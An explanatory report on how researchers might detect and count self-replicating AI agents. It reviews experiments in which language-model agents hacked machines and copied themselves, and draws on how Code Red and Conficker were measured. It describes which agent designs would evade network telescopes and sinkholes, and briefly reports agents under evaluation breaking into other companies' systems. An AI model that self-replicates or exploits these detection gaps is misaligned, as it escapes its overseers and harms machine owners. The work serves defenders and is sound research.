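# Detecting and counting self-replicating AI agents on the internet

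## What a self-replicating AI agent is and what could be counted

A self-replicating AI agent is an AI system that sets up working copies of itself on other machines without a person directing each copy. An agent here is a language model joined to a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to it. With a harness, a model can search the web, write software, log in to distant computers and work on a task for hours. Nearly all agents are run by someone who started them and can stop them. Researchers worry about a group of copies that keeps running with nobody in charge, on machines whose owners don't know the copies are there.

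Anyone trying to stop such a group would want to know its size and would have to estimate it from partial data. A cloud company sees its own machines, a network operator sees the traffic on its own lines, and a website owner sees the site's visitors. Security researchers have used this kind of data for more than twenty years to count the computers that worms and botnets had infected, so their methods and mistakes are the obvious place to start.

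### Worms, botnets and addresses

A worm is a program that spreads by itself from one computer to another over a network. Worms are dangerous because the attacker does not have to break into each machine separately, which is part of how *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines them. According to the report, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005 that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of systems.

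A botnet is a set of infected computers, called bots, controlled by someone other than their owners, often to send spam or flood a website with traffic. Releasing a worm is one way to build a botnet. In the classic design, every bot contacts a command server, a machine the attacker controls, for instructions. Command servers are useful to defenders because anyone who takes one over can observe the bots contacting it.

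When a computer running an agent reports in, an observer sees its IP address, the number that tells the network where to deliver data. An IP address marks a place on the network rather than a particular computer, so counting addresses is an unreliable way to count computers. Many internet companies lend addresses out for a limited time under DHCP (Dynamic Host Configuration Protocol), so a laptop may have a different address tomorrow and be counted twice. Many networks also use NAT (network address translation), which lets a household, an office or a whole mobile carrier share a single public address, so several computers can be counted as one. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

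An identifier is whatever an observer uses to tell one thing from another, such as an IP address, an account, an access key or a name that an agent chooses for itself. An identifier can change while the thing it identifies stays the same (identifier churn), and an observer who misses the change counts that thing more than once (double counting).

### Three kinds of agent

A language model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Anyone with the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, and these models are called open-weight. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. The kind of model an agent uses determines what it has to take along when it copies itself.

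A weight-carrying agent copies the whole weights file to the new machine, or downloads it again from a public site, and then runs the model there. After that it doesn't depend on anyone else. The drawback is the model's size. One model in the experiments below is about 119 gigabytes and needs two expensive GPUs, the specialised processors that most large models run on.

A renting agent copies only its harness, its instructions and its memory, which may be a few pages of notes. It does its reasoning by sending queries to an inference provider, a company that runs AI models on its own machines and sells access to them. Such an agent fits on almost any computer, but it needs a paid account, which the provider can close. The "self" in self-replication is also harder to identify for a renting agent. If it switched from one company's model to another's, it would keep its notes and instructions,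 but a different model would do the reasoning.

In a mixed agent, some copies hold the weights and others send queries to those copies. The infected machines with GPUs act as a private inference provider for the machines without GPUs.

### What experiments have shown

As of 2025, researchers had mostly tested the parts of self-replication separately. Black, Stickland and colleagues built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that cover obtaining resources, copying out a model's weights, installing them on new computers and staying on those computers. They tested five leading models on it and concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving fast.

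A year later, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at Palisade Research, which studies dangerous capabilities in AI, tested the whole sequence from start to finish in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. They placed an agent on one machine and a website with one easily exploited security hole on another, then told the agent to break in and install a working model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered a query. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs (6%), and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 (81%). OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 0 of 47 runs, and GPT-5.4 in 12 of 36. Stronger models have been released since these tests.

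Those rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes little difference for Opus 4.6, which refused in 4 of 40 runs, but GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82. Including refusals lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%, though the higher figure is the right one for judging ability.

A bigger limitation of the 81% figure is that it does not measure agents copying their own models. Claude and GPT run only on servers their developers control, so an agent built on either one cannot copy its own weights. In these tests, it installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, instead. An agent that did this on the open internet would start a population of agents that run on a different model, and it would not be part of that population itself.

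The open-weight models did copy themselves, but less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of the 47 runs it did not refuse. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B, which needs only one data-centre GPU, succeeded in 16 of 48. Air and colleagues then started the smaller model once, on a machine in Canada, with a single instruction. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

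That chain was a demonstration, so it doesn't give a success rate. The team also ran repeated trials in which the attacking agent had to leave behind a copy ready to launch the next attack unaided. The larger Qwen model produced a working copy in 2 of 32 trials, and a mid-sized Qwen model did so in 1 of 16, about 6% in each case. At that rate, most chains would end at the first step unless each copy made many attempts.

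Palisade's agents faced one target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a team led from the University of Toronto, released a worm into a network of 33 isolated hosts (a host is one computer or virtual machine), including Linux servers, Windows machines and small connected devices. A small open-weight model drove the worm, which ran for seven days without human direction in each of 15 runs. On average, it identified the weakness on 31.3 hosts, took control of 23.1 and got a new copy running on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In two runs it reached a seventh generation of copies. The worm worked out an attack for each machine as it went, whereas an ordinary worm carries a fixed list of break-in methods and can be stopped by patching the flaws they exploit.

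The Toronto worm is of the mixed kind, because its copies on weak devices send their queries to infected machines that have GPUs. The seven-day runs did not test whether the worm could set up new model servers on such machines, because the team had too few GPUs. In a separate trial, the worm succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

It spread slowly for a worm. Guan and colleagues say on the project's web page that it took about five days to reach half the network, since each target takes hundreds of queries to the model. The number of infected hosts rose roughly linearly and then flattened, without the explosive early phase that people associate with worms. But a network of 33 hosts left little room for such a phase, so it would be rash to read much into the curve's shape.

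The worm could rewrite its own code, so the researchers did not accept its logs as proof of where it had spread. They also probed each host directly and reported only results that the logs and probes both supported. They required this independent check on their counts even though they owned all 33 machines.

Both experiments relied on GPUs, which most machines on the internet lack. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic, Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied to what extent cheap household electronics could support an agent. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes. Parameters are the numbers in the weights file, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*.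 The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, according to Saxton (2026) in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*. A token is a word or a piece of one, so a page of text would take about half an hour.

Zhou and Freeman also built a simulated network of eight machines that behaved like Android devices and planted an AI worm on one of them. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but struggled to combine them. When small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, with no change to the weights. Based on the past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They think small replicators that carry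 their own weights may be possible soon after, with numbers doubling over days.

Halstead and Righetti study a related but separate danger, that people will use AI to write ordinary worms like WannaCry and NotPetya, which they estimate did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. They leave out worms that can change their own code after release. They see the bottleneck as what they call an elite exploit, a way of breaking in that needs no click from the victim, gives the attacker high privileges and works on more than ten million systems. They surveyed security experts and forecasters, about twenty people in each round. The group's median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled when they were asked to suppose that AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop such exploits.

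A worm of that type contains no model once it is released, so the old counting methods would apply largely unchanged. The Toronto worm avoids the bottleneck because it can use a different ordinary weakness on every machine, but this makes it slower.

### The sceptics, and the world outside the laboratory

Nolan quotes objections to Anthropic's results from Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ. Kurtzer called the experiment "engineered to succeed, and even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." He objected that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were instructed to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

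He is right about the targets, and the researchers mostly agree. Saxton notes that Zhou and Freeman call their own result an upper bound for this reason. Air and colleagues concede that their websites had no firewall or intrusion detection, and that they kept login details where real sites rarely keep them. All 33 Toronto hosts had at least one exploitable weakness, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. So the success rates above don't measure how an agent would fare against a machine picked at random from the internet. They do show that the steps after the break-in no longer stop nearly every model, as they did a year earlier.

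The complaint about instructions concerns what an agent tends to do rather than what it can do. Some evidence supports Kurtzer here too. Air and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, which saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations even as measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But a population could also start with a person who launches an agent on purpose and then loses control of it, or who never wants to control it.

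Size may be the strongest objection. Air and colleagues suspect that the main obstacle outside a laboratory would be finding GPU servers that an agent can both reach and break into. TV boxes are far more common, but at 0.39 tokens a second, a model would need about three days just to write its output for one attack, assuming 200 queries and 500 tokens written for each. Those two figures are invented, though the Toronto team mentions hundreds of queries per target. That pace fits with Anthropic's talk of doubling over days, and it would leave defenders a good deal of time.

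As of the end of October 2026, no public report had confirmed a self-sustaining population of AI agents outside a laboratory. The Toronto worm has never run beyond its isolated network. Saxton quotes the Anthropic paper: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator." Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes thousands of uninvited agents on an abandoned German wiki, but they were trading answers to a test, not copying themselves onto other people's machines.

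This silence is only somewhat reassuring. One specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect runaway AI from open sources, advised defenders to treat agents like human intruders and stop looking for signatures specific to AI. If that is good advice, a small population of agents could already be recorded as a handful of ordinary break-ins.

### One agent, four totals

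Suppose investigators could see everything and found one agent with 1 set of weights, 3 hosts, 12 instances and 40 names. They could defend a count of 1, 3, 12 or 40 AI agents. An instance is one running copy of the agent. Several instances can share a host because they can take turns sending queries to the same model. The names are the accounts and handles that the instances use to deal with the outside world.

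The ratios between these counts also vary. The example has four instances per host, and Anthropic's television experiment had fifteen hosts for a single running model.

Instances are usually the best of the four counts for judging harm, because most of the harm one can imagine from agents comes from work they do, such as fraud or breaking into further systems. The count needs to be reported with the instances' speed, since twelve instances on TV boxes would get less done than one on a GPU server. But if the agent wipes data, the damage depends on the 3 hosts and what their owners kept on them. If it spreads a false rumour, the 40 names matter, because forty accounts that agree with one another look like a crowd.

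Spread depends on the number of places from which a new copy can start and how many new copies each one produces before somebody cleans it up. For a weight-carrying agent, those places are the 3 hosts. A renting agent could put its harness on a thousand machines and still be limited by what its accounts can pay for. The population grows if the average number of new copies per place is above one, and dies out if it stays below one. Palisade has simulated this kind of growth.

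For shutdown the useful figure is the number of things that somebody has to switch off, and it changes with the kind of agent:

| Kind of agent | What has to go | In the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight-carrying | Every host, at nearly the same time, since one survivor can rebuild the rest | 3 |
| Renting | The accounts with the inference provider | Perhaps 1, if all 12 instances share an account |
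| Mixed | The hosts that hold the weights | 1, if only one of the three has a GPU |

The lower two rows slightly overstate what each action achieves. Closing the account stops all 12 instances at once, but the harness remains on 3 machines and will work again with a new key. Disconnecting the one GPU host leaves the instances on the other two hosts unable to run the model until they find another GPU.

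Targeting the single set of weights can work if one company holds the file, because that company can cut off every instance that uses it. If the model is open-weight, thousands of people have lawful copies that nobody can recall. Even then, it is useful to know that the instances share a model, because they are likely to have similar behaviors and weaknesses.

The 40 names are the easiest count to collect from outside, but the poorest guide to the population's size. Counting each name as an instance would overstate the number of instances more than threefold, and counting each as an infected machine would overstate the number of machines by a factor of thirteen.

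The totals also depend on time. The live population is the number of hosts or instances active at one moment, and the footprint is the number of hosts ever infected over a stated period. Suppose the example agent runs for seven days, starting on 3 hosts, and on each of the six nights between them one owner cleans a machine and the agent takes over one it has not infected before. At the end of the week, the live population is still 3 and the footprint is 9. If DHCP also gives each machine a new address every morning, a log of addresses will contain 21 by then. If all the machines are behind one NAT router whose public address changes daily, the log will contain 7. These figures can't be compared with anyone else's unless the period is stated, because a footprint can rise over time but never fall.

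## How Code Red and Conficker were measured

Code Red spread through web servers in the summer of 2001, and Conficker spread through Windows PCs from November 2008. Nobody could inspect the infected machines, which belonged to hundreds of thousands of owners, so researchers counted them by the traffic they sent. A network telescope records a worm's attempts to find new victims, and a sinkhole records an infected machine's attempts to reach its controller. Code Red had no controller, so researchers could only use a telescope. They used both on Conficker, and the two lists of addresses they got mostly didn't match.

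### What a network telescope records

A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses that still receives traffic. Nobody has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so most of the traffic comes from misconfigured machines and programs that scan for weaknesses.

The telescopes described here monitor IPv4 addresses. Each address is 32 bits long, so there are 2^32, or about 4.3 billion. Engineers name a block of addresses by the number of leading bits they share. The addresses in a /8 block share their first 8 bits, so the block contains about 16.8 million addresses, or 1/256 of the total. A /16 has 65,536 addresses and a /24 has 256.

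Code Red searched for computers to infect by generating random addresses and trying each one. Each attempt, or probe, begins with a SYN packet, a short message requesting a connection. When a probe reaches the telescope, a monitor saves the packet's header, which contains the sender's address, the address it tried, and the port, a number that identifies the requested service (websites use port 80). No computer is there to answer, so the connection never opens, the worm never sends its code, and researchers have to infer the infection. A machine that tries port 80 at several unused addresses is probably infected, but it might belong to somebody running a survey.

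Whether a host shows up at all depends on the telescope's size. Say the telescope covers a fraction p of all addresses, and the worm picks every address at random, independently of the others. One probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − p, so n probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of recording the host at least once is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, used this formula to work out how large a telescope has to be. For a /8 telescope, p is 1/256. A host that sends 256 probes hits the telescope once on average, but the chance of recording it is only 63%, because some hosts hit it more than once and others miss it entirely. The chance rises to 98% after 1,000 probes, but is below 4% for a host that stops after 10.

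Smaller telescopes do much worse. A /16 has a 1.5% chance of receiving any of the same 1,000 probes. This matters more now than it did in 2001, because IPv4 addresses have become scarce and their owners want them back. *Through a Smaller Lens*, by Degen, Kempen and colleagues, compared the sizes of telescopes in April 2025 with their sizes ten years earlier. The University of California, San Diego (UCSD) telescope had lost 34% of its addresses, leaving 10.9 million. The Merit telescope in the United States had lost 96%, leaving 476,000. The second and third rows below apply the formula to these sizes.

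| Telescope | Share of IPv4 addresses | Chance after 256 probes | Chance after 1,000 probes | Average wait at 10 probes a second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A full /8 | 1 in 256 | 63% | 98% | 26 seconds |
| UCSD, 2025 | 1 in 394 | 48% | 92% | 39 seconds |
| Merit, 2025 | 1 in 9,000 | 3% | 10% | 15 minutes |
| A /16 | 1 in 65,536 | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.8 hours |
| A /24 | 1 in 16.8 million | 0.002% | 0.006% | 19 days |

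Someone who watched a single address would wait more than 13 years on average.

These delays also distort measurements of a whole outbreak. Moore and colleagues simulated a worm like Code Red with 360,000 vulnerable hosts. The infection curve recorded by a /8 telescope matched the true one, but the curve from a /16 had the wrong shape because the telescope detected fewer than 43% of the infected hosts within any given hour.

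Researchers can correct for the delay if they know the probe rate. Suppose a /16 telescope has recorded 40,000 infected hosts by noon and 61,000 by one o'clock, and each host sends 10 probes a second. The formula gives every unrecorded host a 42% chance of being recorded within the hour. The 21,000 hosts added in that hour should therefore be about 42% of those missing at noon, which means about 50,000 were missing and the true total at noon was about 90,000. Moore and colleagues describe this method, which they take from earlier work by Zou and others. They point out that it assumes hosts probe at a constant rate and nobody cleans up infected machines, neither of which is true in a real outbreak.

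Counting packets would avoid the problem of late arrivals, since the total doesn't depend on every host appearing. But a packet count gives only the number of hosts multiplied by their probe rate, so a thousand hosts each sending ten probes a second produce the same traffic as ten thousand each sending one.

### Code Red, July 2001

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001. It spread slowly because its random-number generator had mistakenly been programmed to start from the same value on every machine, so each newly infected machine tried the same addresses in the same order. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy describe how CAIDA, their internet measurement group at UCSD, used this mistake. The university's network telescope then covered a /8, which included 23 of the early addresses on the worm's list. A newly infected machine tried all 23 within its first fifteen minutes.

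The researchers then disassembled the worm's code and regenerated the list. The first three machines to probe the telescope weren't on it, so the worm could not have found them. These machines seemed to be in Cambridge, Massachusetts; Atlanta; and Foshan in southern China, and the researchers believe whoever released the worm had infected them directly. Researchers can rarely learn this much about an outbreak's origin from a telescope.

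At about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, a version without the mistake began to spread. Each infected machine now tried a different set of addresses, at about 11 probes a second. In *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, Moore and Shannon (2001) combined the telescope's data with data from two /16 networks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. The number of infected hosts grew exponentially from 11:00 until about 16:30, and at the peak the worm infected more than 2,000 new hosts every minute. By midnight, less than 14 hours after the start, it had infected 359,104 hosts.

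Growth is exponential early in a worm outbreak because every infected host finds new victims at about the same rate. It slows when most of the vulnerable machines are already infected. Code Red had begun to slow, but its author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of the month and attack the White House website instead, so the count ends with some vulnerable machines still uninfected.

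The worst gap in the data came at the peak. At 16:30 a campus router began blocking the worm's traffic, which was clogging the network, and this also cut off the telescope's monitor. The team fell back on sampled traffic summaries from the router, so nobody knows how long the rate of 2,000 new hosts a minute lasted. Collection of the summaries was also down from 16:51 to 17:21. Moore and Shannon's graph counts all the hosts first infected during that half hour in a single minute, which produces a spike of 7,700. The average over the half hour was about 260 a minute.

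Moore and Shannon call their total a lower bound, since a telescope receives only a sample of the probes. But sampling alone can't have hidden many hosts while the monitor was working. A host sending 11 probes a second has a 92% chance of appearing in a /8 telescope within a minute and is nearly certain to appear within five. Private networks are a likelier source of undercounting. The data included 390 addresses reserved for private networks, which suggests that the worm had reached other machines on those networks that never appeared in the data.

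The count could also be too high. Before the outbreak, the telescope received probes from 100 to 600 hosts in every two-hour period. An attacker can also forge sender addresses, which makes one machine look like many. For their later paper, the CAIDA researchers counted a host only if it had probed at least two different addresses. The background probes hardly mattered in a count of 359,000 hosts, but they would have seriously distorted the count for a worm that had infected a few hundred.

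A telescope records scanning, so it misses infected hosts that have stopped scanning. Most Code Red hosts went silent in the hour before midnight because the worm was programmed to stop, though nobody had repaired them. To measure patching, CAIDA tested 10,000 of the originally infected addresses directly each day. Only 32% of the machines had the patch by the end of July, and the share rose to 64% after the worm started spreading again on 1 August.

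In the August outbreak, the count also depended heavily on the time of day. The number of active hosts rose sharply around 8 a.m. local time and fell again in the evening. The researchers suspect that many were office PCs whose users didn't know they were running a web server. A two-week log of addresses was even less useful as a count. It had 2 million entries, largely because providers kept reassigning addresses, but no more than 143,000 hosts were active in any ten-minute period.

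On 4 August an unrelated worm, CodeRedII, began to exploit the same flaw. According to CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, it sent only one probe in eight to a random address and aimed the rest at addresses close to the infected machine's own. For a host in another part of the internet, this reduces a /8 telescope's effective share from 1/256 to 1/2,048, so 1,000 probes give a 39% chance of detection instead of 98%. CodeRedII made up for this by sending more probes at once, so CAIDA noticed no change in its traffic when the new worm arrived. It also couldn't tell from the packet headers which hosts had which worm. Moore and colleagues cite a study by Arbor Networks that found three CodeRedII probes for every one from Code Red.

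### Conficker's daily list of names

A sinkhole is a server that defenders run to receive the connections infected machines would otherwise make to their controller. Botnet operators can lose their whole botnet if every bot contacts the same command server, because defenders can get that server shut down. Conficker's creators tried to avoid this problem, and their attempt made a sinkhole possible.

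Machines infected with Conficker looked for new software at a changing list of internet domain names rather than at a permanent command server. Every day, each machine used the date to compute a new list of 250 names, which it tried several times that day. Machines with the same version and a correct clock got the same list. The worm's authors had to register only one of that day's names to send the machines new software, so defenders had to register or block all 250 to keep them out.

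Defenders could also compute Conficker's lists of domain names. In *A Foray into Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, Porras, Saïdi and Yegneswaran worked out how the worm generated the names, computed the lists for several months ahead and registered some names before anyone else could. Counting the infected machines takes far fewer registrations than blocking their controller, because every machine contacts every registered name. In principle, registering one name a day is enough to count the machines infected with one version of the worm.

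When an infected machine looked up one of these names, the internet's directory sent it to the researchers' server. The machine then sent a web request in a form peculiar to Conficker, which differed between the first version, Conficker A, and its successor, Conficker B. The server logged the time, the sender's address and the request, but sent no software back. The researchers couldn't have taken control of the machines anyway, because Conficker ran only software with its creators' digital signature.

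A sinkhole's log contains far fewer false alarms than a telescope's, because people and uninfected machines rarely visit a domain name made of random letters. On 27 December 2008, however, two requests in Conficker B's format reached a name from Conficker A's list, one from Kyiv and one from Buenos Aires. No infected machine could have sent them, because B did not contact its names before 1 January and never used A's list. Porras and colleagues suspected that the requests came from Conficker's authors or from someone who already knew how B would work.

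Each request also contained a tally of how many other machines the sender had infected. The security company F-Secure proposed adding up the highest tally reported from each address. When Porras and colleagues added the tallies, they got "vastly inflated numbers," so the tallies were a worse measure than a list of addresses. One likely reason for the inflation is that Conficker could reinfect the same machine, and each reinfection raised the tally.

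Conficker's creators responded to the loss of their domain names by releasing Conficker C in March 2009. This version was designed to generate 50,000 names a day, spread over about a hundred top-level domains (endings such as .com or .org). The Conficker Working Group, an alliance of companies and researchers, registered or blocked most of the names in time. Conficker C also let infected machines pass updates directly to one another, which was a bigger change because this channel didn't rely on domain names that anyone could register.

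### How many machines had Conficker?

The published figures for Conficker differ by a factor of almost two thousand. The lowest in the table below comes from *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope* by Aben (2009). The highest comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), who had access to nearly six years of sinkhole logs.

| Date | Source of data | What the figure counts | Figure |
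| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 November 2008 | Telescope | Addresses in the busiest hour | 114,911 |
| January 2009 | Sinkhole | Addresses with Conficker A in one day | About 500,000 |
| 25 January 2009 | Telescope | Addresses in one day | 1.27 million |
| 25 January 2009 | Sinkhole | Addresses in one day | 1.51 million |
| Late January 2009 | Running census | All addresses so far | 4.7 million for A, 6.7 million for B |
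| All of 2009 | Sinkhole | All addresses in the year | 223 million |

Some of this range reflects real growth, since Conficker B only appeared at the end of December, but most of it comes from differences in how long people counted. Porras and colleagues found a steady 500,000 or so addresses with Conficker A each day, yet the running total rose by about 100,000 a day. They attributed much of the rise to machines that had already been counted under other addresses. They considered a three-day count a reasonable upper limit and put the active population in early February 2009 at under 1 million for A and under 3 million for B.

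News reports at the time gave higher figures. Aben cites a Computerworld headline from mid-January that put the number of infected PCs at 9 million. Porras and colleagues thought the press figures were "most likely overestimates," and their own numbers support that view.

The table's two counts for 25 January can be compared directly because both instruments were running that day. Their totals were similar, but when Aben compared the lists address by address, only 580,722 addresses appeared on both, which is 38% of the sinkhole's list and 46% of the telescope's. Each instrument missed more than half of the addresses the other recorded, and neither team could have known this from its own list.

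Aben offers several explanations. Some of the machines that probed the telescope didn't have Conficker, and some visitors to the sinkhole may not have had it either. Network operators filtered some of the worm's traffic. Some infected machines reached the web through a proxy server, so the sinkhole logged the proxy's address instead of theirs.

An infected machine could also contact the sinkhole all day while staying nearly invisible to a telescope. Porras and colleagues infected a test machine behind a NAT router and watched it for eight hours. It looked up its list of domain names on schedule but sent very few probes. Aben notes that some machines of this kind might appear in neither log, and concludes from the small overlap between the two logs that the number missing from both could be significant.

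Conficker's random scanning also had a bug. Two of the 32 bits in the addresses it generated never changed, so its random probes could reach only a quarter of the internet. A telescope in the other three quarters would have received none of them. Aben used the bug to work out how the worm was spreading. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the machines scanning for the relevant Windows service had addresses in the reachable quarter, as one would expect by chance. In the early hours of 21 November, the share among newly seen scanners jumped to over 70%, so random scanning must have been the main route of infection. The share later declined as the worm spread in other ways. Conficker B, for instance, also spread through USB sticks, which a telescope can't detect.

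### Six years of decline

Conficker's creators had lost most of their botnet by the spring of 2009 and later abandoned it. The infected machines kept contacting the sinkhole, which gave Asghari and colleagues a rare chance to measure how fast people clean up a botnet that nobody is defending. Their logs run from February 2009 to September 2014.

The researchers tracked Conficker by counting the distinct addresses that contacted the sinkhole each hour, rather than trying to count every infected machine. Over longer periods, a country's total depends heavily on how often its internet providers change their customers' addresses. A German household typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months, so a weekly count would make Germany look far more infected than it was. An hourly count misses machines that are switched off or don't contact the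 sinkhole during that hour, but if it catches roughly the same share each time, it still gives the right rate of decline.

Even this count needed corrections. When the sinkhole broke down, the number of infected machines appeared to fall sharply and then recover, so the researchers removed the 10% of weekly values that differed most from those around them. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind shared addresses, and Malaysia, where the data had unexplained drops lasting months. In China, the count fell suddenly near the end of 2010. The researchers found hints that this was because Chinese users were moving to IPv6, a newer addressing system that the sinkhole could not observe. If so, the machines were still infected but no longer appeared in the log.

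Infections peaked in most countries around the end of 2010, almost two years after defenders had begun taking over the domain names. The sinkhole kept orders from reaching the infected machines but did not stop them from infecting others. At the peak, the median country had about one infected address per thousand broadband subscribers, with countries ranging from one per ten thousand to more than one per hundred. The number then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. In the median country it fell by 37% a year, a rate that halves it in about a year and a half. The decline ranged from about 23% a year in the slowest countries to more than 50% in the fastest.

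Several countries had set up national centres to help internet providers notify customers and clean their machines. Asghari and colleagues found that the centres had no visible effect on how quickly infections declined. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it no longer seemed dangerous. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were reinfected soon after removing the worm. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were apparently less likely than the average user to upgrade.

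Neglecting the machines infected with Conficker was a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses in the log of a more dangerous botnet, GameOver Zeus, also appeared in Conficker's log. Reassigned addresses may distort that figure, but the overlap was still 6% when the researchers compared the logs day by day.

The Conficker Working Group (2010) said its biggest failure was its inability to clean up the infected computers. Nearly a million machines were still infected at the end of the study. DomainTools reported that more than 700,000 addresses were still contacting the sinkholes almost seven years after the worm first appeared.

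### Which AI agents would show up

A telescope works when infected machines choose addresses at random. The conventional, AI-written worms that Halstead and Righetti worry about could well do this. An AI agent could also run an ordinary scanner across random addresses. A telescope would record the agent's probes, but it stores only unanswered requests, so its records would give little sign that an AI was behind them.

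The agents tested so far give no reason to expect such scanning. Guan and colleagues built the Toronto worm to examine each target, and its network of 33 hosts had no internet-sized unused address space for it to probe. In the Palisade experiments, Air and colleagues arranged in advance which machine each copy would attack next, so the results don't show how their agent would search for victims on the open internet.

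An agent that chooses its targets, for example from a list of known websites, may never contact a telescope. If it doesn't, n is 0 and a telescope of any size has no chance of detecting it. Human attackers have already partly shifted toward choosing their targets. Degen and colleagues cite a study that found more scanners on networks with real services than on a telescope. IPv6 has 128-bit addresses, which are too many to scan in full, so scanners there pick their targets from public data. But random scanning is still common. In the April 2025 data, 37% of sources reached a /16 block in each of three separate telescopes within an hour.

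A self-replicating agent could still be easy to notice from close up. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding and no instructions to limit its traffic. Someone monitoring those 33 hosts would have seen plenty of activity, even though none of it would have reached a network telescope elsewhere on the internet.

A sinkhole needs a meeting point that defenders can predict and take over. Agents that rent access to a model come closest to having one, because they must contact an inference provider every time they use the model. *Signals in the Noise* describes traffic to these providers as the most reliable structural detection point currently available, since the strongest models run at a small number of cloud companies. Conficker's domains had almost no legitimate visitors, but an inference provider has many, including people who run legitimate agents, so it would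 have to distinguish the unwanted agents from the rest. Outsiders would find this even harder because they don't have the provider's logs. The paper rates the feasibility of watching this traffic as medium, and nobody has tested its framework on a real case.

The Toronto worm, a mixed agent, also has meeting points, but they are whichever infected computers have GPUs. Defenders can't work out their addresses in advance, as they could with Conficker's domain names. Each newly infected GPU machine can become another meeting point, so taking over one would expose only the copies that depend on it.

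Weight-carrying agents are the worst case for a sinkhole, because a finished copy doesn't need to contact anyone. Air and colleagues saw a partial exception in a minority of successful runs, where the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, although nobody had suggested this. The site could log such a download, but it would look like anyone else's, and each copy needs only one. Even a perfect log would show only how many copies had been set up this way, not how many were still running.

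## Traces that running AI agents leave

Telescopes and sinkholes work because hardly anyone else has a reason to contact them. AI agents leave most of their traces where millions of people and ordinary programs also leave theirs, such as in an inference provider's logs, a cloud company's billing records or a public code repository. Working out who left a trace is therefore often harder than finding it.

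*Signals in the Noise*, published by Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues in June 2026, has the fullest list of these traces. Over twelve weeks, they reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 specialists, including AI security engineers and people who investigate human rights abuses from public data. The list records what specialists expect to see, because the team had no confirmed case of a runaway agent to check it against. In July, agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into other companies' systems, according to Radware's *Cyberthreats Reach the Automated Tipping Point*.

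### Twelve expected traces

Bollinger and colleagues describe twelve traces that cover two dangers. An agent might escape and gather resources, or an authorised agent might gradually go beyond its job inside an institution. In the table, feasibility means how well an outside analyst could detect the trace today, and value means how much it would reveal.

| Layer | Trace | Who can see it | Feasibility | Value |
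| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure | Traffic to inference providers | Network operators, the providers | Medium | High |
| Infrastructure | Unexpected outside connections, or copies on new machines | Mostly hosting and cloud companies | Low (high with regulators' access) | High |
| Infrastructure | Activity in public code repositories, including leaked access keys | Anyone | High | Medium |
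| Infrastructure | Poor security at companies that sell agents | Anyone, in part | Medium | Medium |
| Infrastructure | Habits in how an agent sets up machines and domain names | Anyone, in part | Medium | Medium |
| Behaviour | Published conversations in which an AI disobeys or manipulates its user | Anyone | High | High |
| Behaviour | More thoroughness or skill than the goal requires | The victim | High | High |
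| Behaviour | Plausible explanations that hide what the agent is doing | The agent's operator | Medium | High |
| Behaviour | Odd decisions, such as carrying out every stage of an attack alone | The victim | Medium | Medium |
| Behaviour | Activity at a pace no person could keep up | Websites and their visitors | Medium | Low |
| Institutions | Purchasing, budget and regulatory records | Anyone | High | Medium |
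| Institutions | Reports to AI incident databases | Anyone | High | Medium |

Only one of these traces comes from an agent copying itself, and that trace has the lowest feasibility rating. Public registers list new domain names and security certificates, but hosting companies hold the more useful evidence, which outsiders can't read.

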